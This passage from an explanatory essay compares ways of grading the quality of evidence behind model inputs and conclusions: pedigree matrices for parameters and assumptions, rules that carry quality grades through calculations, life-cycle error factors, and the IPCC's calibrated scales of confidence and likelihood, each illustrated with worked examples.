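Van der Sluijs and colleagues recommend checking the separate scores for any parameter that stands out in the diagram, because the criteria that matter most depend on the parameter. For the ungauged river, the engineer would see from these scores that a few years of measurements would help far more than a better theory of floods.

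### From parameters to assumptions

Some of the most important choices in a model are not numbers. For example, a climate impact study might use one of several available climate models, and that choice has no parameter to vary. Such choices multiply when analysts link several models because, as PBL's *Goals and use* explains, the output of one model often does not fit the input that the next one requires. The analysts then have to make assumptions to fill the gap.

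Kloprogge and colleagues extended the pedigree matrix to these assumptions. They were interested in how far an analyst's own judgement might have shaped each choice. That could happen through political preferences, the habits of a discipline, a liking for one approach, or a shortage of time. Analysts are often unaware of these influences, so nobody can score them directly. Experts can score how much room there was for them, and for this the matrix has only three levels:

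| Criterion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of time, money or data | Hardly affected the choice | Moderately affected it | Without them, a totally different assumption |
| Plausibility | Plausible | Acceptable | Fictive or speculative |
| Alternative assumptions | Hardly any | Limited choice | Ample choice |
| Agreement among peers | Many would assume the same | Several would | Few would |
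| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would assume the same | Several would | Few would |
| Sensitivity to the analyst's views and interests | Hardly sensitive | Moderately sensitive | Sensitive |
| Influence on results | Only local | Greatly determines that step | Greatly determines the final result |

The last criterion replaces the sensitivity analysis. Testing a different assumption properly can require building a new model, so the experts instead estimate how strongly each assumption affects the result. They average the other six scores, and an assumption with a low average and a strong influence is a weak link in the calculation.

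Kloprogge and colleagues tried this on two figures in the Dutch government's fifth Environmental Outlook, a set of projections from 2000. For one of them, the change in the length of the growing season, they found 23 assumptions in the calculation, and a workshop selected the seven most important. Four of these were weak links, including the choice of climate model, the assumption that the economic scenarios were suitable for the Netherlands, and the assumption that the length of the growing season was relevant to report. A sensitivity analysis could not have detected the last of these.

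The other figure was the number of deaths and emergency hospital admissions due to ozone. Its calculation contained 24 assumptions and again had four weak links. The analysts had assumed that the only uncertainty in estimating health effects from ozone levels was in the relative risk, which is how much more common the effects are among people who breathe the ozone. Any published range for the number of deaths would have depended on that assumption. The analysts had also assumed that the global background level of ozone would stay constant.

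The review of the Dutch power-line estimate followed similar steps. In both studies the experts judged influence as well as pedigree, so a group with a shared blind spot could get both wrong. Kloprogge and colleagues found that the results can depend on who is in the group and on details of the procedure. They also point out that a high score for agreement among peers can hide a controversy, because an assumption that most experts would make scores 2 even when a minority strongly objects.

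### A later test on a British energy model

Steve Pye and six colleagues applied the method in a 2018 article to ESME, a model that finds the cheapest way for the United Kingdom to meet its climate targets. The government and its climate advisers have both used the model. Nineteen experts scored nine of its assumptions at a one-day workshop in September 2017. Five of the assumptions came from sensitivity analyses, and the model's developers had suggested the other four. Pye's doctoral thesis, *Innovative approaches to developing deep decarbonisation strategies* (2019), describes the study in detail.

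Pye kept the five criteria for parameters and slightly reworded their levels. He added three criteria on the room for subjective choice but left them out of the average, because they describe the nature of an assumption and not its strength. The experts worked in four groups that changed each session, so that nobody heard the same views all day. They discussed each assumption for five to ten minutes and then scored it independently.

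The main novelty was that experts scored most inputs twice, once for the model's starting year of 2010 and once for 2050. For carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and buries it, the earlier year was 2030 because no large commercial plants existed. The table gives the average over the five criteria, calculated from the scores that Pye lists, for the five inputs from the sensitivity analyses:

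| Input | 2010 (2030 for CCS) | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas price | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Domestic bioenergy supply | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Cost of building gas plants with CCS | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Cost of building nuclear plants | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Maximum rate of building gas plants with CCS | 1.7 | 1.5 |

In the earlier year the scores range from 1.7 to 3.4, and the experts clearly distinguished a gas price that anyone can look up from a building rate for plants that nobody had yet built. For 2050 the scores range only from 1.5 to 2.1, a strength of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. No one can yet measure a gas price in 2050 or check a forecast of it against the real one, and the average validation scores for the 2050 figures were only between 1.1 and 1.8. TIMER's parameters also concerned the future and scored low on validation, which may be another reason their strengths were so close together. The matrix seems to work much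 better for telling measurements from guesses than for telling one guess about the distant future from another. Pye suggests that better support may not be possible for some long-term inputs, and that users should at least know this.

The average scores also hide considerable disagreement. The mean score for theoretical understanding of the gas price in 2050 was 2.1, but one expert gave 0, five gave 1, four gave 2, seven gave 3 and one gave 4. The experts agreed more about the validation of the CCS building rate in 2050, where 12 of the 18 gave a 1.

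The experts' scores for proxy suggest that they did not judge each criterion separately. ESME represents most inputs in the same way in 2010 and 2050, so the proxy scores for those inputs should not have changed, but they were lower for 2050. Pye thinks the experts were also considering how much data was available. If so, a lack of data lowered the scores for both proxy and empirical basis, and the average counted the same weakness twice.

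Pye then plotted the five inputs on a diagnostic diagram, measuring sensitivity by each input's effect on the total cost of the energy system. The maximum building rate for gas plants with CCS fell in the danger zone because it had a strong influence on the cost of meeting the 2050 targets and the weakest pedigree of the five. Pye advises decision makers to be wary of any strategy that relies heavily on CCS. However, an earlier sensitivity analysis of ESME ranked the same input only 20th, according to the card that the experts used in the workshop. An input's measured sensitivity can evidently change with how analysts set up the runs, so the sensitivity axis is worth checking too.

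Two of the nine assumptions were about the model's structure, and the experts had trouble scoring one of them, "perfect foresight". Under this assumption, ESME chooses each investment as if all future prices and costs were already known. Several experts said that nobody intends this as a description of real investors, so it made no sense to score it as a proxy for reality. Five declined to score it. Kloprogge's criteria, such as plausibility and the number of alternatives, might have suited this assumption better.

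The 19 experts spent a full day on the work, not counting the time needed to prepare the cards and do the sensitivity runs. Pye recommends adding the method to the Aqua Book, the British government's guide to using models as evidence, and using it before major policy decisions when there is no time to use it routinely. He doubts that a quicker version would work, because he considers all the steps necessary.

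## Carrying quality grades through a calculation

The diagnostic diagram shows which inputs a modeller should worry about, but it does not grade the model's result, which is all that most readers see. Researchers have tried two ways of carrying the grades through to the result. Costanza and colleagues calculate a grade for the result from the grades of the inputs and keep it separate from the spread. In life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's effects on the environment from raw materials to waste, analysts turn poor scores into wider error ranges, so that a single range covers both spread and quality.

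### Rules for sums and products

In the 1992 scheme, an input's spread and its grade (the averaged pedigree scores) follow different rules:

| Operation | Spread of the result | Grade of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or subtracting | Add the absolute errors | Average of the grades, weighted by the size of each number |
| Subtracting two nearly equal numbers | Add the absolute errors | The same average, cut by up to half |
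| Averaging two independent estimates that nearly agree | Follows from the two spreads | The average, raised by up to half |
| Multiplying or dividing | Add the percentage errors | The lowest grade among the inputs |

Statisticians usually combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a narrower range than adding the errors directly, because some of them cancel. Costanza and colleagues added them directly to keep the arithmetic simple.

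In a sum, the weighting gives large items more influence than small ones. In a product, an error in any factor passes in full to the answer, so the result gets the grade of its weakest factor. Subtraction needs a special rule because it can greatly increase the relative error. For example, 95 ± 1 minus 92 ± 1 is 3 ± 2, which turns an error of about 1% into one of about 67%, so it would make little sense for the difference to keep the grade of the original numbers. The rule for agreement raises the grade, because when two unrelated methods arrive at the same figure, each is some evidence for the other.

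Grades almost always fall during a calculation, sometimes drastically. Costanza and colleagues suspected that many accepted computations would turn out to be of very low quality, especially those with sums and differences of long products. They were willing to change the details of their rules if the rules proved too harsh.

### The value of an acre of wetland

They tried the scheme on an earlier study of what Louisiana's wetlands are worth, in 1983 dollars per acre. One method added up what people would pay for each benefit. Fishing, trapping, recreation and protection from storms came to about $170 a year, ± 20%, with a grade of 0.6. The original study had only question marks for "option and existence value", meaning what people would pay to be able to use the wetlands later, or just to know they exist. They used the new notation to fill the gap with $500 ± 50% and a pedigree of (1, 0,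 1), which gives a grade of 0.2. The grade for the total is the weighted average, (170 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2)/670 = 0.3.

The other method estimated the value from the solar energy that the wetland's plants capture. It gave $700 ± 25%, with a grade of 0.5. The total from the first method also rounds to $700, so Costanza and colleagues took the two results as support for each other and gave the combined estimate a grade of 0.6, higher than the grade of either method.

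They calculated the total value of an acre by dividing its yearly value by a discount rate, the percentage by which people value next year's money less than this year's. They put the rate at 5% ± 50%, with a grade of 0.4. The result was $15,000 an acre ± 80%, with a grade of 0.4 because of the discount rate.

The increase to 0.6 is hard to justify. Without the $500, the first method gives $170 and the two methods disagree by a factor of four. The $500 came from studies of other areas and scored 0 for data, which the matrix reserves for pure guesses. Costanza and colleagues think agreement by chance was unlikely, but a guess that could lie anywhere between $250 and $750 could easily agree by chance. The rule also makes agreement easier for vague estimates, because it compares the gap between two numbers with their average spread. Read literally, it would give the full increase to estimates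 of $400 ± 40% and $700 ± 25%. The increase to 0.6 did not affect the final grade, because the discount rate would have held it at 0.4 anyway.

The spread is also inaccurate, because adding percentages is a good approximation only when the errors are small. Here it gives ± 80% around $15,000, or $3,000 to $27,000. Dividing the lowest yearly value by the highest discount rate gives about $6,500, and dividing the highest value by the lowest rate gives about $36,400.

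Still, the graded table is more useful than the original, which gave the yearly value of shrimp as $10.85 and had no figure for what may be the largest item. The grades show research funders that their money should go to the option and existence value or the discount rate.

### Turning scores into error

Weidema and Wesnæs (1996), in *Data quality management for life cycle inventories*, adapted the pedigree matrix to life-cycle data and tried it on the energy needed to produce a kilogram of rye bread. The Swiss database ecoinvent, which lists the inputs and emissions of industrial and agricultural processes, uses a version of their matrix. Its scores run the opposite way from those of NUSAP, with 1 as the best and 5 as the worst:

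| Indicator | Score 1 | Score 5 | Error factor for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Verified measurements | Unqualified estimate | 1.5 |
| Completeness | All relevant sites, over a long enough period | Unknown, or a few sites over a short period | 1.2 |
| Age | Under 3 years from the period studied | Over 15 years, or unknown | 1.5 |
| Place | The area studied | Unknown or distinctly different area | 1.1 |
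| Technology | The same firms, processes and materials | Laboratory scale or a different technology | 2.0 |

An error factor of 2 means a range from half the value to twice the value. Each input also gets a basic factor that depends on the type of quantity. Carbon dioxide emissions have a low basic factor because analysts can calculate them from the fuel burned. Carbon monoxide emissions have a higher one because they depend on the boiler and how well it is maintained.

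The factors combine as the root of their summed squared logarithms:

F = exp √[(ln U1)² + (ln U2)² + (ln U3)² + (ln U4)² + (ln U5)² + (ln Ub)²]

U1 to U5 are the factors for the five indicators, and Ub is the basic factor. The 95% range runs from the value divided by F to the value multiplied by F. Logarithms turn multiplication of the factors into addition, and taking the square root of the summed squares is the usual way to combine independent errors.

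GHG Protocol's *Quantitative Inventory Uncertainty*, guidance for companies that calculate the greenhouse gases from their products, uses this formula with four ratings from "very good" to "poor". Its example is a toner cartridge that prints 50,000 pages. One input is the electricity the printer uses, 63 kilowatt-hours, a figure taken from an older printer model:

| Aspect | Rating | Factor U | (ln U)² |
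|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Fair | 1.20 | 0.033 |
| Completeness | Very good | 1.00 | 0 |
| Age | Fair | 1.20 | 0.033 |
| Place | Poor | 1.10 | 0.009 |
| Technology | Poor | 2.00 | 0.480 |
| Basic factor for electricity | | 1.05 | 0.002 |

The last column sums to 0.558. Its square root is 0.747, and exp(0.747) is 2.11, so the range is about 30 to 133 kilowatt-hours. The poor rating for technology accounts for most of that sum. If every other rating had been "very good", F would still have been 2.0. Squaring makes the largest factor dominate, so within a single input this formula behaves much like the weakest-input rule.

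The guidance then combines all the inputs and reports a total of 155 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, with a range of 141 to 170. That range can't be right, because the printer's electricity accounts for 53 kg of the total, and the range just calculated for it could by itself take the total from about 127 to 214. Applying the method that GHG Protocol describes to the guidance's own intermediate figures gives roughly 73 to 328 kg. Although the company in the example rated every input honestly, the final chart would still show an error of about 10%.

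### Checking the factors against data

Both ecoinvent and the GHG Protocol acknowledge that the factors are experts' estimates. Ciroth (2012), in *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*, tried to replace them with measured ones. He grouped existing records by the score they would receive and measured the scatter of values in each group. He then calculated the factor for each score by dividing its group's scatter by that of the best-scoring group.

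For reliability, Ciroth used the European register of industrial pollution, which labels each emission "measured", "calculated" or "estimated". The measured emissions had the widest scatter. His explanation is that measurements pick up real variation between plants, while people tend to estimate in similar ways. Someone guessing a transport distance, for example, will say 50 or 75 kilometres, and seldom 48 or 79. The ratio for estimates was therefore below 1, which would have meant that estimating reduces error, so he inverted it and got 1.37. The inversion is weakly justified, because agreement among estimates doesn't show how far they are from the truth.

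Ciroth got higher factors for reliability from a German database and recommended them to be on the safe side. They rose from 1.54 for score 2 to 1.69 for score 4, then jumped to 43.6 for unqualified estimates. He judged the last figure "probably too high" and left the cell empty. He may well have been right, but that decision again relied on expert judgement, and this cell matters most to anyone worried about guesses.

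The other factors came from narrow sources. Those for completeness came from the weights of 150-gram yoghurt cups in Berlin supermarkets, and those for age and technology came from vehicle emissions. The vehicle data show that the effect of a score can depend heavily on the substance. When Ciroth widened the sample from 2010 alone to the years since 1990, the scatter of carbon dioxide emissions rose by a factor of 1.01, while that of sulphur dioxide rose by a factor of 3.86 because regulation had changed the fuel. The proposed factor for old data is 1.29, regardless of substance.

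Ciroth's factor for the worst technology score is 2.80, compared with the experts' 2.00. If the new factors simply replace the old ones in the toner example, F rises from 2.1 to about 3.2. But Ciroth lists the new factors as geometric standard deviations, which express scatter as a multiplying factor, and the formula uses the squares of geometric standard deviations. Squaring the new factors first would give a range of about 6 to 650 kilowatt-hours. So the same ratings can produce very different ranges, depending on which table of factors is used.

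ecoinvent kept the experts' factors in its 2013 guideline and noted that those for reliability and technology might be too low. When Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*, published the new ones in a journal, they called them a first analysis that could change, and said that some score descriptions were open to interpretation. The matrix itself has been stable. In an encyclopedia entry, Amini Toosi (2026), in *Pedigree matrix*, still describes it with the five indicators of 1996.

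Different scorers seem to use the matrix in similar ways. In Weidema's *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle* (1998), seven people scored the same ten datasets. They agreed on most scores and usually differed by one level on the rest. But one level can matter. If the printer's technology rating had been "fair", F would have been 1.6.

The formula also widens a range equally in both directions. *The application of the pedigree approach to the distributions foreseen in ecoinvent* (Muller, Lesage and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to ranges of other shapes. One of Muller's rules for this, set out in the 2012 report, is that poor scores must not move the best estimate. But an older printer probably uses more electricity than a new one, so the likely direction of the error is known. Readers would learn more from the note "taken from an older model" beside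 the number than from the factor.

### Three rules on one flood estimate

The engineer with the ungauged river now needs to know how much damage floods will cause in an average year. The calculation multiplies three inputs:

| Input | Value | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses in the flood zone | 500 ± 2% | A count | 0.9 |
| Damage to a flooded house | €40,000 ± 30% | Insurers' records of past claims | 0.8 |
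| Chance of a flood in a given year | 2% ± 10% | A hydrologist's opinion from a map | 0.2 |

The answer is €400,000 a year. Its grade can be the average or the lowest of the three grades. The added-error rule gives a range instead of a grade. To calculate that range, the engineer uses the life-cycle matrix to score the hydrologist's opinion as a qualified estimate of unknown representativeness, which adds two factors of 1.2 to the stated ± 10%.

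Suppose the engineer then finds 36 years of lost gauge records. The chance of a flood estimated from them is also 2% a year, but the range is 0.9% to 4.4% because 36 years is a short record for a flood that comes once in 50 years on average. The grade for this input rises to 0.8.

| Rule | With the hydrologist's opinion | With the gauge records |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Weakest input | 0.2 | 0.8 |
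| Added error | €270,000 to €590,000 | €170,000 to €920,000 |

The average gives a fairly high grade, 0.6, to a result that depends on one person's opinion. It can also rise without any new evidence. If the engineer splits the damage into €30,000 for the building and €10,000 for its contents, both from the same insurers' records, the calculation has four inputs and the average rises to 0.7. Large models are especially prone to this because they contain many routine inputs. Weighting by size, as Costanza and colleagues do for sums, helps when the guess is also the largest item, but the factors of a product have no sizes to compare.

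The weakest-input rule gives a result the grade of its worst input, so a single guess lowers the grade, however little that guess affects the result. Suppose the engineer multiplies by 0.98 to allow for empty houses, and that figure is a guess graded 0.1. The whole result is then graded 0.1, although the adjustment could hardly change it by more than a few per cent. The grade also doesn't show whether there is one guess or several. If the insurers' records turned out to be invented and their grade fell to 0.2, the result would still be graded 0.1.

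An analyst could avoid the first problem by applying the rule only to inputs that appreciably affect the result. But identifying them requires a realistic range for each guessed input, and a guess seldom comes with one.

Added error fails more seriously, because it makes the result look worse after the engineer replaces an opinion with 36 years of records. The hydrologist's range was narrow only because the hydrologist was confident. If one colleague put the chance at 5%, the damage would be €1 million a year, and if another put it at 1%, the damage would be €200,000. Both figures are outside the range of €270,000 to €590,000, even though the engineer had widened it for weak support. The life-cycle matrix could not have widened it enough, because even an input with the worst score on all five indicators gets a factor of only about 2.5, and an opinion can easily be wrong by more than that.

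The main objection to turning scores into error is that weak support means nobody knows how large the error is, and it may be small. Well-supported quantities often turn out to vary more than people thought, as with the measured emissions in the European register. Converting scores into error is reasonable for typical industrial data, where analysts have some experience of how far off a substitute figure tends to be. For a quantity nobody has ever measured, analysts have no such experience to base the conversion on.

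### Ranks used as quantities

Pedigree scores are ranks, but averaging them assumes equal steps between levels, and that assumption can decide which of two inputs looks stronger. An input that scores 4 and 0 on two criteria has the same average as one that scores 2 and 2. If experts thought that level 4 deserved a 5, the first input would come out ahead, and if they raised level 2 to a 3 instead, the second would. Neither change alters the order of the three levels used here. Costanza and colleagues warn against putting grades into "complex, hyperprecise mathematical manipulations", although their own rule for sums multiplies grades by dollars.

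The life-cycle matrix gives each score its own factor, so it does not assume equal steps between scores. It does assume that each score corresponds to a definite amount of error, and the sulphur dioxide figures are evidence against that. Taking the lowest score requires only that the levels be ordered, so it is the easiest of the three rules to defend on this point, as long as the scores come from the same scale.

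The engineer doesn't have to choose a single rule. They can calculate the spread with ordinary error propagation, without extra factors for weak support, and name the weakest influential input beside the result. The estimate would then read "€400,000 a year, or €300,000 to €530,000 if the hydrologist's 2% is about right; the 2% is one person's opinion from a map". This is longer than a grade of 0.2, but a town councillor can understand it without a key and ask what a gauge would cost.

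## The IPCC's scales of confidence and likelihood

The IPCC has to describe how well supported thousands of findings are, and hundreds of scientists from many disciplines write them. The physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment (2021) had 234 authors from 65 countries, who drew on more than 14,000 papers, according to CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The IPCC uses calibrated language, in which certain words have fixed meanings, so that "likely" means the same thing whoever writes it. Its confidence scale grades how well founded a finding is, and its likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome.

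A pedigree applies to a number, but an IPCC label applies to a whole statement, so authors can get a higher rating by making a weaker claim. For example, the evidence that a region will become wetter is always at least as strong as the evidence that its rainfall will increase by 20%. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask for findings that are general enough to reflect the evidence but not so general that they lose their meaning.

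### How the guidance developed

The IPCC at first had no common vocabulary for uncertainty. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the history of the IPCC's calibrated language, reports that only Working Group I, which covers the physical science, used uncertainty terms in the First Assessment of 1990. Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, added verbal confidence statements in the Second Assessment.

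Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment. They offered a numerical confidence scale and terms for the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement. They also advised authors on which kind of statement suited each kind of uncertainty. Working Groups I and II adopted the guidance, though each chapter team adapted it to its own literature. Working Group III, which covers cutting emissions, did not.

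All three working groups used calibrated language in the Fourth Assessment of 2007, but in different ways. A four-page note from 2005 let each group choose between several approaches. Working Group III used only the terms for evidence and agreement, while Working Groups I and II used confidence and likelihood and sometimes interpreted them differently. One likely reason is that the 2005 note also expressed confidence as odds, such as "about 8 out of 10 chance". A reader comparing "high confidence" in one volume with "likely" in another was in effect comparing two probability scales.

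In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that all three working groups adopt Working Group III's terms for evidence and agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues finished their note that November. It made evidence and agreement the starting point for every group and removed the odds from the confidence scale.

IPCC authors used the 2010 note for both the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. The IPCC deliberately left it unchanged to keep the two consistent. Box 1.1, Figure 1 in the Sixth Assessment cites the note as the source of the authors' step-by-step procedure.

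The Seventh Assessment, now in preparation, appears to be using the same note. CMCC's late-2025 slides for reviewers of the assessment's draft special report on cities cite the note and reproduce its scales. According to an IPCC progress report, Working Group Vice-Chairs trained each of the cities report's chapter teams in the uncertainty language. There is no obvious public sign of a revised note, though one could still appear. The Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning* reports that governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 and could not agree when the main reports should be ready.

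### Evidence, agreement and confidence

An author team starts by rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (theory, data, models or expert opinion), amount, quality and consistency. The team also rates agreement on the finding as low, medium or high, which refers to agreement across the scientific community rather than within the team. Consistent evidence doesn't always produce agreement. For example, ten small studies that share a flawed method may all reach the same result and still leave most researchers unconvinced.

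The combination determines what the team may write:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or a probability if possible | Confidence or a probability if possible | Confidence or a probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability if possible |
| Low agreement | Evidence and agreement terms only | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability if possible |

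When a team cannot assign a confidence level, it publishes only the evidence and agreement terms, such as "limited evidence, medium agreement". The note has no specific rule for three of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. Its writers later explained that teams should assign confidence for those combinations too, whenever they can.

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It increases with evidence and agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues provide no formula, so two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. The lack of a formula avoids the false arithmetic of averaging pedigree scores. But their guidance note describes its levels less closely than a pedigree matrix does. An expert scoring a parameter's data can check whether they came from "a small sample of direct measurements", while an IPCC author has to decide what counts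 as "medium" evidence.

The single grade for evidence also combines things that the pedigree matrix keeps separate. A finding with good theory and little data might get the same grade as one with plenty of data and no theory. The traceable account, the passage in a chapter that describes the evidence and agreement and shows how the team reached its label, is supposed to supply the missing detail. In its slides, CMCC tells authors that the text should explain what scientists have learned since the last assessment, why the topic matters, what the current understanding is, and how confident the authors are.

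Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence is not a probability. "High confidence" doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right, so nobody should multiply confidence levels. A finding with low confidence isn't necessarily false either. A hydrologist's guess about an ungauged river might deserve low confidence and still be close to the truth. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and to explain why. Where the evidence is overwhelming, authors can leave out the label and state a fact, as the Sixth Assessment did in calling it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

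Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an assessment before the group discussion starts, because people in a group tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The experts in the TIMER workshop discussed each parameter before scoring it, which may be why their scores tended to differ by group.

### The likelihood scale

Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability:

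| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "virtually certain" is also "likely". The boundaries are meant to be fuzzy, so a 65% chance may count as "likely". When authors know the probability more precisely, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers to a term. This is sensible because readers often interpret the terms differently from the table.

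Mastrandrea and colleagues' guidance note reserves "about as likely as not" for outcomes with a probability near one half. Authors may not use it to express a lack of knowledge. Saying that an outcome has a 50% chance is a much stronger claim than saying "I don't know". Under the note, an author who has no idea whether something will happen should write "limited evidence, low agreement".

A likelihood can come from statistics, model runs or expert opinion. A "likely" based on a hundred years of measurements looks the same as one based on a panel's judgement, just as the two rivers' ± 12 did. To address this, the note restricts when authors may use a likelihood.

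### How precise a statement may be

The restriction is part of a list of six situations, A to F, which runs from the least knowledge to the most:

| | What the authors know about a quantity | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement terms, without a confidence level |
| B | Whether it will go up or down, but not by how much | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms |
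| C | Its order of magnitude | The same, plus confidence in any assumption that strongly affects the estimate |
| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence only |
| E | The probability of an event or of a range of outcomes | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| F | A full probability distribution | A graph or percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

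In E and F, authors don't have to state the confidence level because readers can assume it is at least high. A bare "very likely" in an IPCC report is therefore supposed to mean that the probability is at least 90% and that this probability is well supported.

The entries for the engineer's two rivers would differ under these rules. The gauged river has a range with a probability, so its entry could read "120, with a 95% range of 108 to 132". The hydrologist also gave a range for the ungauged river, but a single opinion from a map hardly justifies high confidence in a 95% probability. That entry would fall under D and might read "108 to 132 (low confidence)", with the reasons in the text. Both entries give the same range, but the second has no percentage. Weak support limits the form of the statement, as well as adding a label to it. This is probably the note's most useful idea for anyone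 who wants to keep guesses from looking like measurements.

The rules depend on authors being honest about which situation they are in, and a confident hydrologist would choose E. They also give less guidance on how to handle something too poorly known to quantify but too important to leave out. *Uncertainty* reports that authors of the Fourth Assessment left out rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets and noted that they had done so. A levee built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise is very different from one built for the top. The 2010 note encourages authors to describe the extremes of a distribution, in numbers if possible and otherwise in words.

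Mastrandrea and colleagues did not intend the list to rank the quality of the science, and they stopped calling it a "hierarchy", as an earlier version had, because the best form of statement depends on the subject. A sociologist who can say only that a policy increases public support may have done better work than a modeller who gives a full probability distribution.

### A Sixth Assessment finding, from chapter to summary

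CMCC's slides trace a finding through three levels of the Sixth Assessment's physical science volume: a section of chapter 8, the chapter's executive summary and the Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line. The finding concerns extratropical cyclones, the large storms that bring much of the rain and snow outside the tropics.

The section begins with the previous assessment, which had projected more rain and snow from these storms because warmer air holds more moisture. It then cites seven studies from 2015 to 2019 that support the increase in the Northern Hemisphere. Comparisons with reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather, support the explanation that the extra rain comes from the extra moisture and not from stronger winds. The section concludes with "high confidence" that the storms will bring more precipitation in most regions. This conclusion gives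 a direction but no amount, so it is situation B. Several lines of evidence agreed, so "high" is easy to understand.

The authors also report a study that found fewer of these storms in northern summers. The study's models gave widely different results, especially over North America, and the authors assigned this finding "low confidence". The passage shows why the two findings received different labels, but it gives no grade for evidence or agreement because the authors went directly from the studies to the confidence levels.

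The section also assesses whether the storm tracks, the paths that the storms usually follow, will move towards the poles. The labels for these findings changed on their way to the summary:

| Storm track | Section of the chapter | Chapter's executive summary | Summary for Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Hemisphere | Will "likely" shift | "Likely" | "Likely", for summer storms, in the long term and with high emissions |
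| North Pacific | "More likely than not" to shift | "Medium confidence" | "Medium confidence" |
| North Atlantic | "Unlikely" to have a simple shift | No separate statement | "Low confidence" in projected changes |

For the North Pacific, a probability of more than 50% became a confidence level. The authors may have judged the models not good enough to justify a probability, in which case the note supports the change. But readers cannot recover the "more than 50%" from the summary, and the passages in the slides do not explain the switch.

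The two North Atlantic labels mean different things. "Unlikely" is a claim about the storms, giving a simple shift at most a one in three chance. "Low confidence" means that researchers don't know much about what the storms will do. Someone planning a harbour in Ireland might conclude from the section that the storms will probably not just move north, and from the summary that nobody can tell. The section also expresses "low confidence" in regional changes to storm tracks, and the summary's label may come from there. The main benefit of a traceable account here is that the report gives section numbers beside each summary finding, so a determined reader can go back and find the difference.

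### Findings that depend on other findings

The Southern Hemisphere shift is rated "likely" only under high emissions. The label does not include the probability that emissions will be high, which depends on governments and economies rather than the physics of storms. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend grading the cause and the effect separately in such cases.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that the sea at a port will rise by more than a metre this century, and a 90% chance that such a rise would flood the container terminal. The probability of both is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the team could write that this flood is "unlikely". A port manager would then miss the most useful part of the assessment, that the terminal will very probably flood if the sea rises that far. The team could keep this information by using two labels, calling a rise of more than a metre "unlikely" and flooding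 "very likely" if that rise happens.

Separate labels also suit the way the IPCC divides its work. Working Group I can judge how far the sea will rise, and Working Group II can judge what a given rise would do, without either having to assess the other's subject. The quality of their evidence may differ greatly, since engineers can survey a terminal's height to the centimetre, but the behaviour of ice sheets is much harder to predict.

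A separate label for the assumption that the lines cause leukaemia would have improved the Dutch power-line estimate. But someone who repeats a finding with two labels may give only one of them. A headline that the port's terminal is "very likely" to flood would be accurate about the effect but badly misleading about the risk, because readers would take the good support for one part as support for the whole.

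### How authors use the scales

Authors have used these terms more and more often. The summaries of the Fourth Assessment averaged 4.3 calibrated terms per page, while the IPCC's two 2019 special reports, on land and on the ocean and ice, had 11.0 and 10.8. Confidence has largely displaced the other scales in summaries. It accounted for 79% of the calibrated terms in the summary of the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, 94% in the land summary and 98.5% in the ocean summary.

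The choice of scale depends partly on who is writing. In the 2018 report, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms and had 42% of the report's authors with Working Group I experience. This is mostly reasonable, since physical scientists have more models that produce probabilities. An author who works on reducing emissions explained in an interview that much of the literature in that field, on subjects such as gender and social impacts, is not numerical.

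Terms that express low certainty are fairly common in the chapters but nearly disappear in the summaries. Words for evidence and agreement also become rare: there were none in the 2018 summary, and they made up 1.5% and 0.5% of the terms in the two from 2019. Interviews with 12 authors of the 2019 reports and two IPCC officials suggest why. Authors expected governments to object to less solid findings, and one imagined them saying, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." They also wanted to use the limited space for solid findings.

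This filter is defensible in a summary, but it often omits weak knowledge instead of flagging it. It also limits what modellers can learn from the IPCC's experience, because a summary can leave out a doubtful finding, whereas a model needs a value for every parameter, including the ones nobody knows.

The interviewed authors also disagreed about what the scales mean. Most treated the evidence and agreement grid as a conversion table, in which medium evidence and medium agreement make medium confidence. Some of these kept the original terms in the chapter and converted them for the summary, while others converted everything except ambiguous combinations such as robust evidence with medium agreement. Two interviewees thought that a confidence statement also means the authors vouch for the finding. One of them compared an evidence and agreement statement to saying "don't come to me if it turns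 out wrong".

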